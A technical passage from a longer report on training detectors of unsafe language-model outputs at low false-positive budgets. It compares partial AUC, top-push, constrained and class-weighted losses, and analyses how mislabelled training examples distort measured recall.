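Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization*, removed the need to form pairs. With the penalty (1 − d)², the average over all pairs equals the variance of the unsafe scores, plus the variance of the selected safe scores, plus (1 − m)², where m is the mean unsafe score minus the mean selected safe score. In the thirteen-output example these terms are 0.054, 0.010 and 1.174, which again total 1.24. The loss can then be computed with one term per example, using a single learned threshold to select the top safe examples. A batch of 64 unsafe and 512 safe examples needs 576 terms instead of 32,768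 pairs. For a fine-tuned language model the speedup is probably small, since running the model on 576 texts takes far longer than 32,768 subtractions.

### Other ranges, and a floor on recall

Some applications exclude the lowest false positive rates, as the X-ray test did. *Large-scale Optimization of Partial AUC in a Range of False Positive Rates* (Yao, Lin and Yang, 2022) gives a method for training neural networks in this setting. If the range covers positions k₁ + 1 to k₂ in the ranking of safe examples, the loss is the sum of the k₂ largest penalties minus the sum of the k₁ largest. In the example, a range from 10% to 20% covers only the safe output at 0.70. The top two safe outputs produce three errors and the top one produces two, which leaves one error in three comparisons.

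Leaving out the top positions makes training less sensitive to outliers. In safety data, some of the highest-scoring "safe" examples may be unsafe outputs that the labellers missed.

For a linear detector with a hinge penalty, each of the two sums is convex, but their difference generally isn't, so training may end at a solution that is only locally good. Both sums also have kinks where examples swap positions. Yao and colleagues smooth each sum f with its Moreau envelope, which replaces the value at the current weights w with

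min over v of [f(v) + ‖v − w‖² / 2μ].

The minimising v is a nearby set of weights with a lower loss, and μ controls how far away it may be. Each update has three steps:

1. Find a point v₂ near w that lowers the sum of the k₂ largest penalties, using random samples of the data.
2. Find a point v₁ near w that lowers the sum of the k₁ largest penalties in the same way.
3. Move w in the direction v₂ − v₁. Subtracting v₁ cancels the part of the movement that comes from the top k₁ safe examples.

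The extra generality weakens the worst-case guarantee. The bound on the number of updates needed to reach accuracy ε grows as 1/ε⁶ for this method, 1/ε⁴ for SOPA and 1/ε³ for the method of Jiang and colleagues. Halving ε multiplies these bounds by about 64, 16 and 8. The papers define accuracy slightly differently, and worst-case bounds are a poor guide to actual running times. An operator whose range runs from zero to the budget has no k₁ term to subtract, and can use SOPA or the method of Jiang and colleagues.

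Two-way partial AUC ignores recall below a floor. To optimise it, Zhu and colleagues add a second set of worst-case weights, over the unsafe examples. With a recall floor of one third, only the unsafe outputs scored 0.80 and 0.40 count, and one of their four comparisons with the two highest-scoring safe outputs is correct. The loss concentrates on the lowest-scoring unsafe examples, which is risky if some of them are mislabelled. For noisy labels, *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reversed partial AUC that gives the hardest examples less influence.

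Anyone implementing the two-way loss should check which unsafe examples it selects. The formulas in Zhu and colleagues and in Jiang and colleagues have the same mismatch as Yang and Ying's. For a recall floor of α, they select the lowest-scoring fraction α of unsafe examples, when they should select the lowest-scoring fraction 1 − α.

### Half a relevant example per batch

At a 0.1% false-positive budget, a minibatch of 512 safe examples contains an average of 0.5 examples from the highest-scoring 0.1%, and 60% of batches contain none. The table shows how the number of relevant examples falls as the false-positive range narrows. Its last column uses the approximate size of the training set in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), which had 29,710 prompt-response pairs, about 3.6% of them harmful.

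| Upper end of range (β) | Average number in a batch of 512 | Batches with none | Number among 28,600 safe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | Almost none | 2,860 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.6% | 286 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 60% | 28 |
| 0.05% | 0.26 | 77% | 14 |

The simplest minibatch method selects the highest-scoring fraction β of the safe examples in each batch. Zhu and colleagues point out that this method is not guaranteed to converge and that its error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size. At a 0.1% false-positive budget, the selected fraction of 512 safe examples is less than one example. If training always used the single highest-scoring safe example instead, that example would fall outside the true top 0.1% in 60% of batches. The model would in effect be trained for a wider range of false-positive rates, and that range would vary from batch to batch.

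SOPA's stored cut-offs correct this bias, because each τᵢ uses many batches, rather than one, to estimate the penalty that only a share β of safe examples exceed. But relevant examples are still rare, so even with an accurate cut-off, 60% of batches at a 0.1% budget would contribute nothing to the model's weights. The rest would contribute large, noisy updates, because the algorithm divides the gradient by β. Zhu and colleagues' bound on the number of updates is proportional to 1/β, so narrowing the range from 10% to 0.1% multiplies the bound by 100.

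For SOPA-s, the benefit depends on how much weight the running average gives to earlier batches. In the main experiments, 90% of each new estimate came from the current batch. If the batches are independent, this makes the estimate about as steady as an average over 1.2 batches. Taking only 10% from the current batch would make it about as steady as an average over 19, but more of the estimate would come from penalties computed with older versions of the model. Zhu and colleagues report that tuning this setting improved their results.

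Another remedy is to train on a wider range of false positive rates than the budget allows. At a β of 5%, a batch of 512 safe examples holds about 26 relevant ones. Zhu and colleagues tuned β, trying 10%, 30% and 50% when their targets were 30% and 50%. An operator with a 0.1% budget could train on the highest-scoring 1% or 5% of safe examples and keep whichever version has the highest recall at 0.1% on held-out data. The held-out check is essential because a detector can do well over a wide range and still fail at the budget. Detector B from the previous section catches nothing at a 1% false positive rate, but would have a normalised partial AUC of 0.80 over the range up to 10%.

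A wider range also reduces the risk of overfitting. Narasimhan and Agarwal proved a bound on how much worse partial AUC can be on new data than on the training data. The bound's term for safe examples scales roughly as 1/(β√n₋), so a range ten times narrower needs about 100 times as many safe examples to keep that term constant. Jiang and colleagues proved a tighter bound for their formulation, in which the term scales roughly as 1/(βn₋) and ten times as many are enough. Since βn₋ is k, the number of safe examples in the range, the second bound fits the intuition that a detector can lower its loss by memorising the safe texts when the loss depends on only 28 of them at a time.

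Probes can avoid the minibatch problem. A probe reads stored activations, and at two bytes per number, 4,096 activations for each of a million safe outputs take about 8 gigabytes. The probe can therefore rescore all the safe outputs at every training step and select the true top k. Narasimhan and Agarwal's method handles only linear models and processes all the data at each step. Neither limitation matters much for a linear probe, though Yao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for deep learning because of them.

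### Comparisons with cross-entropy

Zhu and colleagues compared their algorithms with cross-entropy on image and molecular data. On Melanoma, a naturally imbalanced set of medical images, SOPA reached a partial AUC of 0.809 for false positive rates up to 30%, against 0.778 for SOPA-s and 0.765 for cross-entropy. SOPA's standard deviation across runs was 0.025, so its lead over cross-entropy is suggestive at best. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with 80% of the positive examples removed, SOPA scored 0.877 against 0.845 for cross-entropy, with much less variation between runs. All the methods started from a network already trained with cross-entropy, so the results support partial AUC as a second stage of training but don't show how it performs alone. The tests also used false positive ranges at least 30 times as wide as a 1% budget, with batches of 64, so the shortage of relevant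 examples hardly arose.

The closest test on text is DACTYL, in which Thorat and Caines trained classifiers to recognise AI-written text. They compared cross-entropy with deep X-risk optimisation, a family of methods that, like partial AUC losses, train on comparisons between positive and negative examples. ("X-risk" here does not mean existential risk.) Cross-entropy was slightly better on test texts from their own dataset, and X-risk optimisation was better on texts from other sources.

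The two approaches differed sharply in a mock deployment on student essays from outside the dataset. At the lowest false positive rate each achieved, the X-risk classifier flagged 0.66% of human essays and 84.16% of AI-written ones, while the cross-entropy classifier flagged 91.41% and 85.72%. Thorat and Caines take this as evidence that training on comparisons generalises better.

However, the size of the gap is hard to interpret. A classifier that flags human essays more often than AI-written ones does worse than guessing, so the experiment compares a working detector with a broken one. The two also operated at very different false positive rates, and the figures don't show how many AI-written essays the cross-entropy classifier would have caught at 0.66%. With only two training approaches, the experiment can't separate the benefit of comparing pairs from any benefit of concentrating on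 the top of the ranking. Still, the result suggests that a small lead for cross-entropy on familiar data may not last on new data.

No published study appears to have trained a detector of unsafe outputs on partial AUC and compared it with one trained on cross-entropy at a false positive rate of 1% or less. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* compares six ways of training classifiers on its harmful and harmless responses, but all six are standard cross-entropy or variants that reweight or resample the examples.

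The closest result comes from Llorente-Saguer's Soft-AUC, which scores prompts and optimises the full AUC. Its direction was on average 9° from the difference in mean activations. That rotation came with the 9-point gain in recall at a 1% false positive rate, which suggests that a modest change to a probe can matter at the top of the ranking. The study didn't include a probe trained with cross-entropy, so the gain may not be specific to ranking losses. Its 100 harmless training prompts were also too few for a partial AUC loss at 1%, because only one of them would have fallen in that range.

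## What do top-of-ranking losses, error constraints and class weights do instead?

Simpler methods than partial AUC losses can train for the same part of the ranking. Some penalise a safe output more the higher it ranks, some make the false-alarm budget a training constraint, and some keep cross-entropy but give the rare unsafe examples extra weight. Extra weight is the easiest to add, but it often changes little for an operator who sets the threshold separately.

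### Penalties that grow with rank

Rudin (2009), in *The P-Norm Push*, started from the height of a safe output, meaning the number of unsafe outputs that score no higher than it does:

hⱼ = Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) ≤ s(zⱼ)].

Her loss raises each height to a power p and adds the results, Σⱼ hⱼ^p. In the thirteen-output example from the previous section, the unsafe outputs score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and the two highest safe ones score 0.90 and 0.70. The safe output at 0.90 scores above two unsafe outputs and the one at 0.70 scores above one, so their heights are 2 and 1. The other eight safe outputs have height 0. With p = 1 the loss is 2 + 1 = 3, the number of wrongly ordered pairs, so minimising the loss maximises AUROC. With p = 4 the loss is 16 + 1 = 17, and the share due to the safe output at 0.90 rises from 67% to 94%.

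Rudin compared two rankings of seven unsafe and seven safe outputs. From top to bottom, the first has two unsafe outputs, five safe, five unsafe and two safe. The second is the reverse. With no false alarms allowed, the first catches two unsafe outputs and the second catches none, yet the second has fewer wrongly ordered pairs (24 against 25). The second has the lower loss for p = 1 and p = 2, and the first has the lower loss from p = 3 onwards.

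Training needs a smooth penalty in place of the count. The switch comes at p = 4 with the penalty Rudin used, exp(s(zⱼ) − s(xᵢ)), and at p = 7 with a logistic penalty. So p has no fixed relation to a false-alarm budget, and an operator would have to tune it on held-out data.

The exponential penalty has a convenient property, because the sum over pairs separates:

Σⱼ (Σᵢ exp(s(zⱼ) − s(xᵢ)))^p = (Σᵢ exp(−s(xᵢ)))^p × Σⱼ exp(p·s(zⱼ)).

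Each safe output therefore receives a share of the downward push proportional to exp(p·s(zⱼ)). If the eight low-scoring safe outputs are at 0.10, the one at 0.90 receives 18% of the push when p = 1 and 56% when p = 4. The shares would also be far more uneven if every score were ten times as large.

In one run on simulated telescope data, with 1,000 training examples and about 18,000 test examples, raising p from 1 to 64 lowered Rudin's test AUROC from 0.837 to 0.829. The test penalty measured with a power of 16 fell by 84%, which is a drop of about 11% after taking the sixteenth root to return to the scale of a height. Rudin also proved that a larger p needs more training examples, since the loss then depends on the few examples that rank highest.

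### Letting one safe output set the threshold

As p grows, the p-th root of Rudin's loss approaches the largest single height, maxⱼ hⱼ. This limit is the infinite push. Its value in the example is 2. Rakotomamonjy (2012), in *Sparse Support Vector Infinite Push*, gives a version with the hinge penalty,

maxⱼ (1/n₊) Σᵢ max(0, 1 − s(xᵢ) + s(zⱼ)),

and describes an algorithm that Agarwal published for it in 2011. That algorithm keeps one variable for every pair, which means 100 million variables for 1,000 unsafe and 100,000 safe examples.

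Li, Jin and Zhou (2014), in *Top Rank Optimization in Linear Time*, got rid of the pairs. The safe output that stands above the most unsafe ones is always the one with the highest score, so it is enough to compare each unsafe output with that one:

(1/n₊) Σᵢ ℓ(s(xᵢ) − maxⱼ s(zⱼ)).

With the squared hinge loss from the previous section, the three comparisons with the safe output at 0.90 give penalties of 0.90, 1.21 and 2.25, an average of 1.45. Li and colleagues call this method TopPush. Its loss is the partial AUC loss with k = 1, and its training time grows with the number of examples instead of the number of pairs.

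Accuracy at the top, which Boyd, Cortes and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy at the Top*, introduced for search engines, puts the threshold t at the score that a share τ of all examples exceed. The loss counts mistakes on both sides of it:

Σⱼ 1[s(zⱼ) ≥ t] + Σᵢ 1[s(xᵢ) < t].

This sets the share of all examples that are flagged, not the false positive rate. The two are nearly equal in natural traffic, but training sets usually contain a much higher proportion of unsafe examples. If 3.6% of the training examples are unsafe and τ is 1%, even a perfect detector can place only 28% of the unsafe examples above the threshold. The original algorithm also solves a separate optimisation problem for every training example. On a dataset of 768 medical records, Li and colleagues found that it took 45 minutes, while the infinite push took 26 seconds and TopPush took 5 milliseconds. All three ranked about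 12% of the positive records above every negative one.

TopPush aims for no false alarms on the training data, but Li and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for new data. Their bound limits the share of unsafe outputs that rank below a fraction δ of safe ones, where δ is proportional to √(log n₊ / n₋) for n₊ unsafe and n₋ safe training examples. With 1,000 unsafe and a million safe examples, and the unstated constant set to 1, δ is about 0.26%. A million safe examples therefore support a claim about a false positive rate of a few in a thousand, not one in a million.

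### Carrying the highest safe output forward

TopPush handles only linear detectors in its original form. Mácha, Adam and Šmídl (2020), in *DeepTopPush*, extended it to neural networks that learn from minibatches. A batch of 32 with 16 safe examples is a poor guide to the top of the ranking, because its highest safe score corresponds to a false positive rate of about 6%. Their remedy relies on scores changing slowly between updates:

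1. Draw a minibatch and add the safe example that had the highest score in the previous one.
2. Score every example in the enlarged batch and set t to the highest safe score.
3. Update the model with the TopPush loss, using t as the threshold.
4. Remember which safe example set t, and carry it into the next batch.

Once DeepTopPush happens to draw the highest-scoring safe example in the dataset, it keeps that example in every batch until another outscores it. This requires storing only one index, whereas SOPA, described in the previous section, stores a cut-off for every unsafe example. DeepTopPush's method works only for tracking the maximum. To track the 286th-highest of 28,600 safe outputs, the position that matters at a 1% budget, Mácha and colleagues would recommend large batches instead.

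The update also has to account for how the threshold t changes with the model's scores. In an earlier version of the paper, Adam, Mácha and Šmídl (2020) show that if t is treated as a constant, training can lower the loss by scaling up all the scores, which lifts the unsafe outputs past the old threshold. The top safe output's score rises too, so the ranking stays the same and the scores grow without limit. The correct gradient pushes the scores of unsafe outputs up and the score of the top safe output down.

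### Writing the budget into the training problem

The operator's problem, as the first section set it out, already contains a constraint. A Lagrange multiplier λ turns it into a price on false alarms:

max over λ ≥ 0 of min over s and t of [miss(s, t) + λ(FPR(s, t) − α)].

Each round of training adjusts the detector and threshold to lower the expression in brackets, then raises λ if the false positive rate exceeds α and lowers λ otherwise.

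Both rates are counts, so gradient descent needs a smooth approximation of each, and the approximation of the false positive rate becomes loose when α is small. Suppose the approximation uses the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(t − s)), and every safe output's score s is exactly 5 below the threshold t. The true false positive rate is zero, but the estimate is 0.67%. That error hardly matters with a 20% budget, but it is two thirds of a 1% budget and 13 times a 0.05% budget.

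A hinge stand-in, max(0, 1 + s − t), where s is the score and t the threshold, never underestimates the number of false positives, but it overcounts them and so leaves much of the budget unused. A safe output that scores 9 above the threshold counts as ten false positives. Among 10,000 safe outputs, ten such outliers would use up a 1% budget on their own, even though the true false positive rate would be only 0.1%. Training would then sacrifice recall by raising the threshold or distorting the scores to satisfy a limit that the detector already met.

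One partial fix is to keep updating the detector with the smooth stand-in for the false-alarm count but adjust λ with the actual count. The actual count is noisy because, at a 0.1% budget, most batches of a few hundred safe examples contain no false alarms, so the adjustment has to use an average over many batches.

*Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* removes the constraint by substitution. The method in *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (2018) expresses the threshold that satisfies a limit on a rate as a quantile of the scores, and puts an estimate of that quantile into the loss. For a false-alarm budget this gives

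(1/n₊) Σᵢ ℓ(s(xᵢ) − q),

where q is the estimated score that a share α of safe outputs exceed. TopPush is the extreme case in which q is the highest safe score. Mácha and colleagues tested a version that takes q from the current batch.

None of these methods produces a threshold that is ready to use. Training lowers the scores of the particular safe examples that determine t, but it has no such effect on new ones. More than a fraction α of new safe outputs will therefore tend to score above t, even when the constraint holds exactly on the training set. The operator should keep the trained scores and set a new threshold on held-out safe outputs, which the guarantees in a later section also require.

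### What the older experiments found

Li and colleagues compared linear detectors on seven public datasets, with 30 random splits of each. They measured the share of positives that score above every negative, which is what TopPush optimises. TopPush beat logistic regression, the linear form of cross-entropy training, on all seven datasets. On network-intrusion data, TopPush reached 63%, compared with 22% for logistic regression and 56% for a support vector machine with tuned class weights. On spam, TopPush reached 13% and logistic regression 7%. Logistic regression had the higher average AUROC on six of the seven datasets, so TopPush's better results at the top of the ranking usually came with a worse ranking overall.

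Mácha and colleagues measured recall at a 1% false positive rate, with ten runs per method. Their baseline was cross-entropy with class weights. They could not run TFCO, an existing method for constrained training, on SVHN because it ran out of memory.

| Data | Weighted cross-entropy | DeepTopPush | Quantile from the batch | Constrained training (TFCO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing images) | 63.1% | 75.4% | 74.1% | 73.3% |
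| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 49.4% | 70.2% | 66.3% | 67.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84.7% | 91.1% | 91.1% | – |
| 3A4 (drug molecules) | 57.8% | 60.1% | 65.9% | 54.6% |

The specialised methods do better in nearly every cell. The exception is TFCO on the molecules, where its results also varied most between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With batches of 32, the batch quantile is the highest of about 16 safe scores, so that method trained for a false positive rate near 6%. It still did well at 1%, which fits the earlier advice to train on a wider range than the budget.

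These are small image networks, and Mácha and colleagues call their architectures suboptimal. The gain was smaller in their one test on a large pretrained network, the image classifier EfficientNet. They replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to recognise turtles. Recall at the top of the ranking rose from 68% to 70%, or five more of the 250 turtle images. Detectors for language models usually start from a pretrained model too, so their gains may be closer to this smaller one.

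The paper's most quoted result is that DeepTopPush detected 46% of malware at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The test set held about 65,600 harmless files, so that rate corresponds to about two thirds of one false alarm. The experiment shows that roughly half the malware outscored practically every harmless file in the sample, but the test set is too small to establish a false positive rate that low. Malware also made up 87% of the training files, so the experiment tests detection at a very low false positive rate but not with rare positives.

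DeepTopPush took 6% to 10% longer per pass through the data than weighted cross-entropy, and up to 30% longer in the earlier version, so training time is not an obstacle to using it.

### One extreme safe output

The weakness of these losses is that a single example can change them a lot. Suppose we add a safe output to the thirteen-output example and it scores 0.97, higher than all the others.

| Loss | Before | After |
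|---|---|---|
| Wrongly ordered pairs (p = 1) | 3 | 6 |
| P-norm push, p = 4 | 17 | 98 |
| Partial AUC error, top two safe outputs | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| TopPush error | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

All four measures rise sharply here because the example is small. With 10,000 safe outputs, one additional safe output can change the share of wrongly ordered pairs by at most about 0.01 percentage points and the partial AUC error over the top 1% by at most about one percentage point, but it can still move the TopPush error from 0 to 100%.

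In ten runs by Adam and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the DeepTopPush loss fell almost to zero on the training images but rose on the test images, even though the ranking of the test images was improving. They advise against using the loss to choose between versions of a model. Recall at the false-positive budget is a better criterion, provided the budget allows more than a handful of false alarms on the validation data.

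Focusing on the single highest-scoring safe example is riskier in safety data, where that example may be an unsafe output mislabelled as safe. TopPush would then put all its effort into lowering the score of a correct detection, which would also lower the scores of similar unsafe outputs. A loss that averages over the 100 highest-scoring safe examples would reduce the influence of one such error to about a hundredth, but it would offer less protection if many of the 100 were mislabelled.

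### Why class weights mostly move the threshold

With a class weight w, the loss counts each unsafe example w times:

−w Σᵢ log p(xᵢ) − Σⱼ log(1 − p(zⱼ)),

where p is the detector's estimated probability that a text is unsafe. Consider all the texts that look alike to the detector, and let η be the share of them that are unsafe. The value of p that minimises their expected loss satisfies

p/(1 − p) = w × η/(1 − η).

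The weight multiplies every text's odds by the same number. A text with higher η still gets a higher p, so the ranking doesn't change, and neither does recall at any false positive rate. But a fixed cut-off on p now corresponds to a different η. If 3.6% of examples are unsafe and w is 27, which gives the two classes equal total weight, flagging texts with p above 0.5 is the same as flagging texts with η above 3.6%. Recall will therefore jump for an operator who uses the default cut-off of 0.5, but it won't change for one who sets the threshold from safe traffic.

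Resampling has the same effect on the odds. Raising the unsafe share from 3.6% to 20%, whether by repeating unsafe examples or by dropping safe ones, multiplies the odds by about 6.7. Dropping safe examples also leaves too few of them at the top of the ranking. Reaching 20% with about 1,100 unsafe examples would mean discarding roughly 24,000 of 28,600 safe ones, so the highest-scoring 1% of safe examples would contain about 44 instead of 286.

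The argument assumes that the model can fit the true probabilities. A linear probe generally can't, so the weights influence where on the ROC curve it fits best. If the detector minimises weighted errors, the cost rule from the first section says this is where the slope equals the safe class's total weight divided by the unsafe class's. Detector A, the hypothetical detector with recall f^0.05, has a slope of 1 at a false positive rate of 4.3%, so equal total weights would make training target that rate. With 3.6% unsafe examples and no weights, the target would be about 0.13%. To target a 1% budget, the unsafe class would need about 20% of the total weight. Cross-entropy follows this rule only loosely, but the rule suggests that fully balancing the classes can make training target a false positive rate well above a small budget.

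Focal loss, published in 2017 for object detection, reduces the weight of examples the model already gets right. It multiplies the cross-entropy of an unsafe example by (1 − p)^γ and that of a safe one by p^γ, where p is the predicted probability that the example is unsafe. With cross-entropy alone, 10,000 safe outputs with p = 0.01 contribute 100 to the loss, and one safe output with p = 0.9 contributes 2.3. With focal loss at γ = 2, they contribute 0.01 and 1.9. Focal loss therefore concentrates on high-scoring safe outputs, somewhat as a partial AUC loss does, but it can't target a particular budget because it weights each example by its own p rather than its rank. It also emphasises low-scoring unsafe examples, including mislabelled ones. Anthropic's probes use a softmax to apply a similar emphasis to the tokens within a single exchange, as a later section describes.

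### Six strategies on harmful responses

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* compares these options on prompt-response pairs, 3.6% of which are harmful. For each of five classifiers, the researchers tried standard cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. They kept the strategy with the highest validation recall, and used F1 to choose between strategies within 0.02 of each other. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall on a test set with about 249 harmful and 6,749 safe pairs.

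| Classifier | Selected strategy | Recall | Implied FPR | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | Weighted loss | 87.6% | 1.1% | 0.885 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 71.5% | 1.7% | 0.706 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | Oversampling | 75.9% | 2.1% | 0.685 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Standard cross-entropy | 75.5% | 1.5% | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86 million) | Oversampling | 75.1% | 1.7% | 0.646 |

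No strategy consistently performed best. Plain fine-tuning does not work well under this imbalance, according to the paper, yet it performed best for DeBERTa-v3. Undersampling and weighted oversampling never performed best, which fits the objection to discarding safe examples, though five comparisons are a small sample.

The table can't show how much the choice of strategy mattered, because the study gives test results only for the winners, and each row combines a strategy with a different classifier. Selecting on recall is also a problem, because a strategy that merely shifts the scores can gain recall at a given cut-off by raising more false alarms, without improving the ranking. It would be more useful to run all six strategies on the same classifier and compare their recall at the same false positive rate.

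### When plain cross-entropy is enough

Training with cross-entropy and then choosing a threshold separately is a sensible default for a language model fine-tuned on at least several hundred unsafe examples. Such a model is flexible enough that class weights should have little effect on how it ranks outputs, and its training data probably matter more. Llama Guard's average precision on the responses in this study was 0.252 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning it with an ordinary weighted loss on labels that matched the researchers' definition of harm raised this to 0.885.

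A specialised loss is more likely to help a linear probe. It also needs a large set of safe examples, and someone must have checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. If both conditions hold, a quantile or partial AUC loss is worth trying as a second stage after cross-entropy. TopPush suits the rarer case where even one false alarm is unacceptable. A 1% budget on 28,600 safe examples allows 286 false alarms, but TopPush doesn't use that allowance because it bases the threshold on the single highest-scoring safe example.

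## What do mislabelled positives do to training?

The losses in the previous two sections assume that every training label is correct. In safety data, a sizeable share of the examples labelled unsafe can be safe (noisy positives), and some of the examples labelled safe are unsafe (hidden positives). If the noisy positives are a random mix of safe outputs, training still favours the right detector but needs more data. If most of them are one kind of safe output, training rewards the detector for flagging that kind, and more data doesn't help.

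### Where the wrong labels come from

Labelling every training example by hand is expensive, so language models supply many of the labels. WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, two popular training sets for safety detectors, mix human and model labels, according to *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025).

These automated judges make a fair number of mistakes. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge's hate speech labels disagreed with human labels on 13.6% of about 7,800 outputs from an existing benchmark and on 12.4% of 900 newer ones. On the existing benchmark, its most common error was to call a harmless output hateful.

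Other judges also err mostly by finding harm where people find none. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), a judge found harm more often than two human reviewers did, and its "no harm" verdicts always matched the reviewers' consensus. *SARSteer* (2025), which tests a defence for language models that take spoken input, had people check 500 of a judge's verdicts. Of the 226 outputs the judge called unsafe, 43 (19%) were safe. Only 3 of the other 274 were unsafe.

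The share of positives that are mislabelled is one minus the judge's precision, so it rises as unsafe outputs become rarer. In the *SARSteer* sample, 37% of outputs were unsafe, and the judge wrongly flagged 14% of the safe ones. With the same error rates on a pool that is 1% unsafe, 93% of the judge's positives would be wrong. Ordinary traffic probably contains fewer outputs that the judge would mislabel, but a team that uses a judge to collect positives from live traffic should still expect far more than 19% to be wrong.

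People also disagree with each other. In an 80-example sample in *Chain of Risk* (2026), pairs of human annotators gave a model's final response the same rating 84.3% of the time, slightly less often than judge-human pairs did (86.7%). *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) examined 39 cases in which a vote of five model judges and a vote of three people disagreed about harm. The severity was borderline in 24 cases, the answer depended on cultural context in 10, and the models were clearly wrong in 5. A label for a borderline output can only be judged right or wrong against a particular written policy.

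Labels made under someone else's policy are another source of error. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a detector for harmful prompts, whose developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which it disagreed with public benchmarks. They concluded that 77% of its apparent misses were safe prompts labelled harmful, such as "Tell me a joke about men". Only 3% of its apparent false alarms, by their judgment, were harmful prompts labelled safe. The smaller of their two models missed 9.5% of the prompts labelled harmful, so roughly 7% of the harmful labels were wrong under the developers' policy, not counting wrong labels that the model agreed with. The developers had an interest in blaming the benchmarks, although they accepted 97% of the false alarms as the detector's errors.

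Synthetic data can add mislabelled positives because a model asked to write or translate harmful text may refuse, and the refusal can then enter the training set labelled as harmful. HaloGuard's developers typically lost 5% to 20% of their harmful translations to refusals, depending on the language. Their filter, based on English phrases, missed a refusal in Swahili, so they switched to comparing the meaning of each text with 16 standard refusals. Refusals in other languages had similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.95 and genuine content scored 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separated the two.

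Finally, a team may have one label for a whole conversation but want a detector that scores each reply. If one of a conversation's 20 replies is unsafe and every reply gets the conversation's label, 19 of the 20 positives are wrong.

### Random errors keep detectors in the right order

Suppose a share a of the positives are safe outputs drawn at random from safe traffic, and every example labelled safe really is safe. At the threshold where the false positive rate is f, the detector flags a share TPR(f) of the truly unsafe outputs. It also flags a share f of the mislabelled ones, since they are ordinary safe outputs. Measured recall is therefore

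(1 − a)·TPR(f) + a·f.

If 20% of positives are mislabelled, a detector with 80% true recall at a 1% false positive rate has a measured recall of 64.2%, assuming it flags the mislabelled examples at the same 1% rate as other negatives. Those examples add the same amount to every detector's measured recall at a given false positive rate, so the gap between two detectors shrinks by a fifth but their ranking stays the same.

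The same holds for partial AUC up to a false positive rate of β. When both are divided by the maximum possible value, the measured partial AUC is (1 − a) times the true one, plus aβ/2. Two-way partial AUC needs more care because it also sets a floor on recall. With 20% of positives wrong, a floor of 50% on measured recall amounts to a floor of about 62% on true recall. With a floor of 80%, even a perfect detector would score almost nothing at a 1% budget, because its measured recall would be only 80.2%.

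For the full AUROC, a similar identity covers errors in both classes. Let b be the share of examples labelled safe that are really random unsafe outputs. Then

measured AUROC = (1 − a − b)·AUROC + (a + b)/2,

a relation that Menon and colleagues published in 2015. With a = 20% and b = 1%, a true AUROC of 0.98 appears as 0.88. As long as a + b is below 1, the detector with the higher measured AUROC has the higher true one. Xie and colleagues point out that training for AUROC therefore doesn't require anyone to know a or b, whereas training for accuracy does.

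The result no longer holds for a fixed false-positive budget when some of the labelled negatives are hidden positives. If b is the fraction that are hidden positives and f is the true false positive rate, the measured false positive rate becomes (1 − b)f + b·TPR(f). When b is 0.1%, a detector with 80% recall has a measured false positive rate of at least 0.08%, even if it raises no false alarms, and this uses most of a 0.1% budget. A later section covers how these labelling errors affect thresholds and test results.

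Cross-entropy has the same protection against random errors. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, state the usual assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class, not on its content. Under this assumption, the probability that a text is labelled unsafe rises linearly with the probability that it is unsafe, provided that unsafe texts are more likely than safe ones to get that label. A model that learned these label probabilities perfectly would rank texts in the correct order.

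Label noise can still increase ranking error when data are limited. Xie and colleagues proved a bound on the ranking error that training adds. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − a − b), where a and b are the fractions of positive and negative labels that are wrong, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. If 20% of positives and no negatives are wrong, matching the bound for clean labels takes about 1.6 times as many examples. If 95% of positives are wrong, as with inherited conversation labels, it takes 400 times as many.

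An experiment on safety data is consistent with this. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained a 395-million-parameter detector on 127,465 examples after randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels.

| Share of labels flipped | F1, 395-million-parameter detector | F1, smaller T5 model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.0 | 80.0 |
| 10% | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| 20% | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| 30% | 80.6 | 75.4 |

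The larger model lost only 2.5 points with almost a third of its labels flipped. But Na reports recall at a 1% false positive rate (44.8%) only for the detector trained on the original labels, so we can't tell from these results how even random label noise affects recall at a small false-positive budget.

### Errors of one kind change what the detector learns

Now suppose the 20% of positives that are mislabelled all belong to one borderline type of safe output, which makes up 0.05% of safe traffic, and the budget is a 0.1% false positive rate. A detector that flags the whole type gains 20 points of measured recall and uses half its budget. Because only 80% of the positives are truly unsafe, another use of that half would need to add 25 points of true recall to match the gain. Training therefore favours flagging the type over any alternative that adds less than 25 points of true recall.

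The table compares two hypothetical detectors that both use the full 0.1% false-positive budget. One flags none of the outputs of this type, and the other flags all of them, which leaves 0.05% for other false alarms.

| | Ignores the type | Flags the type |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 60% | 50% |
| Measured recall from truly unsafe outputs | 48% | 40% |
| Measured recall from the mislabelled type | 0% | 20% |
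| Total measured recall | 48% | 60% |

The worse detector scores 12 points higher. The same number of wrong labels on random safe outputs would add only 0.02 points of measured recall at this budget, because the detector flags 0.1% of safe outputs.

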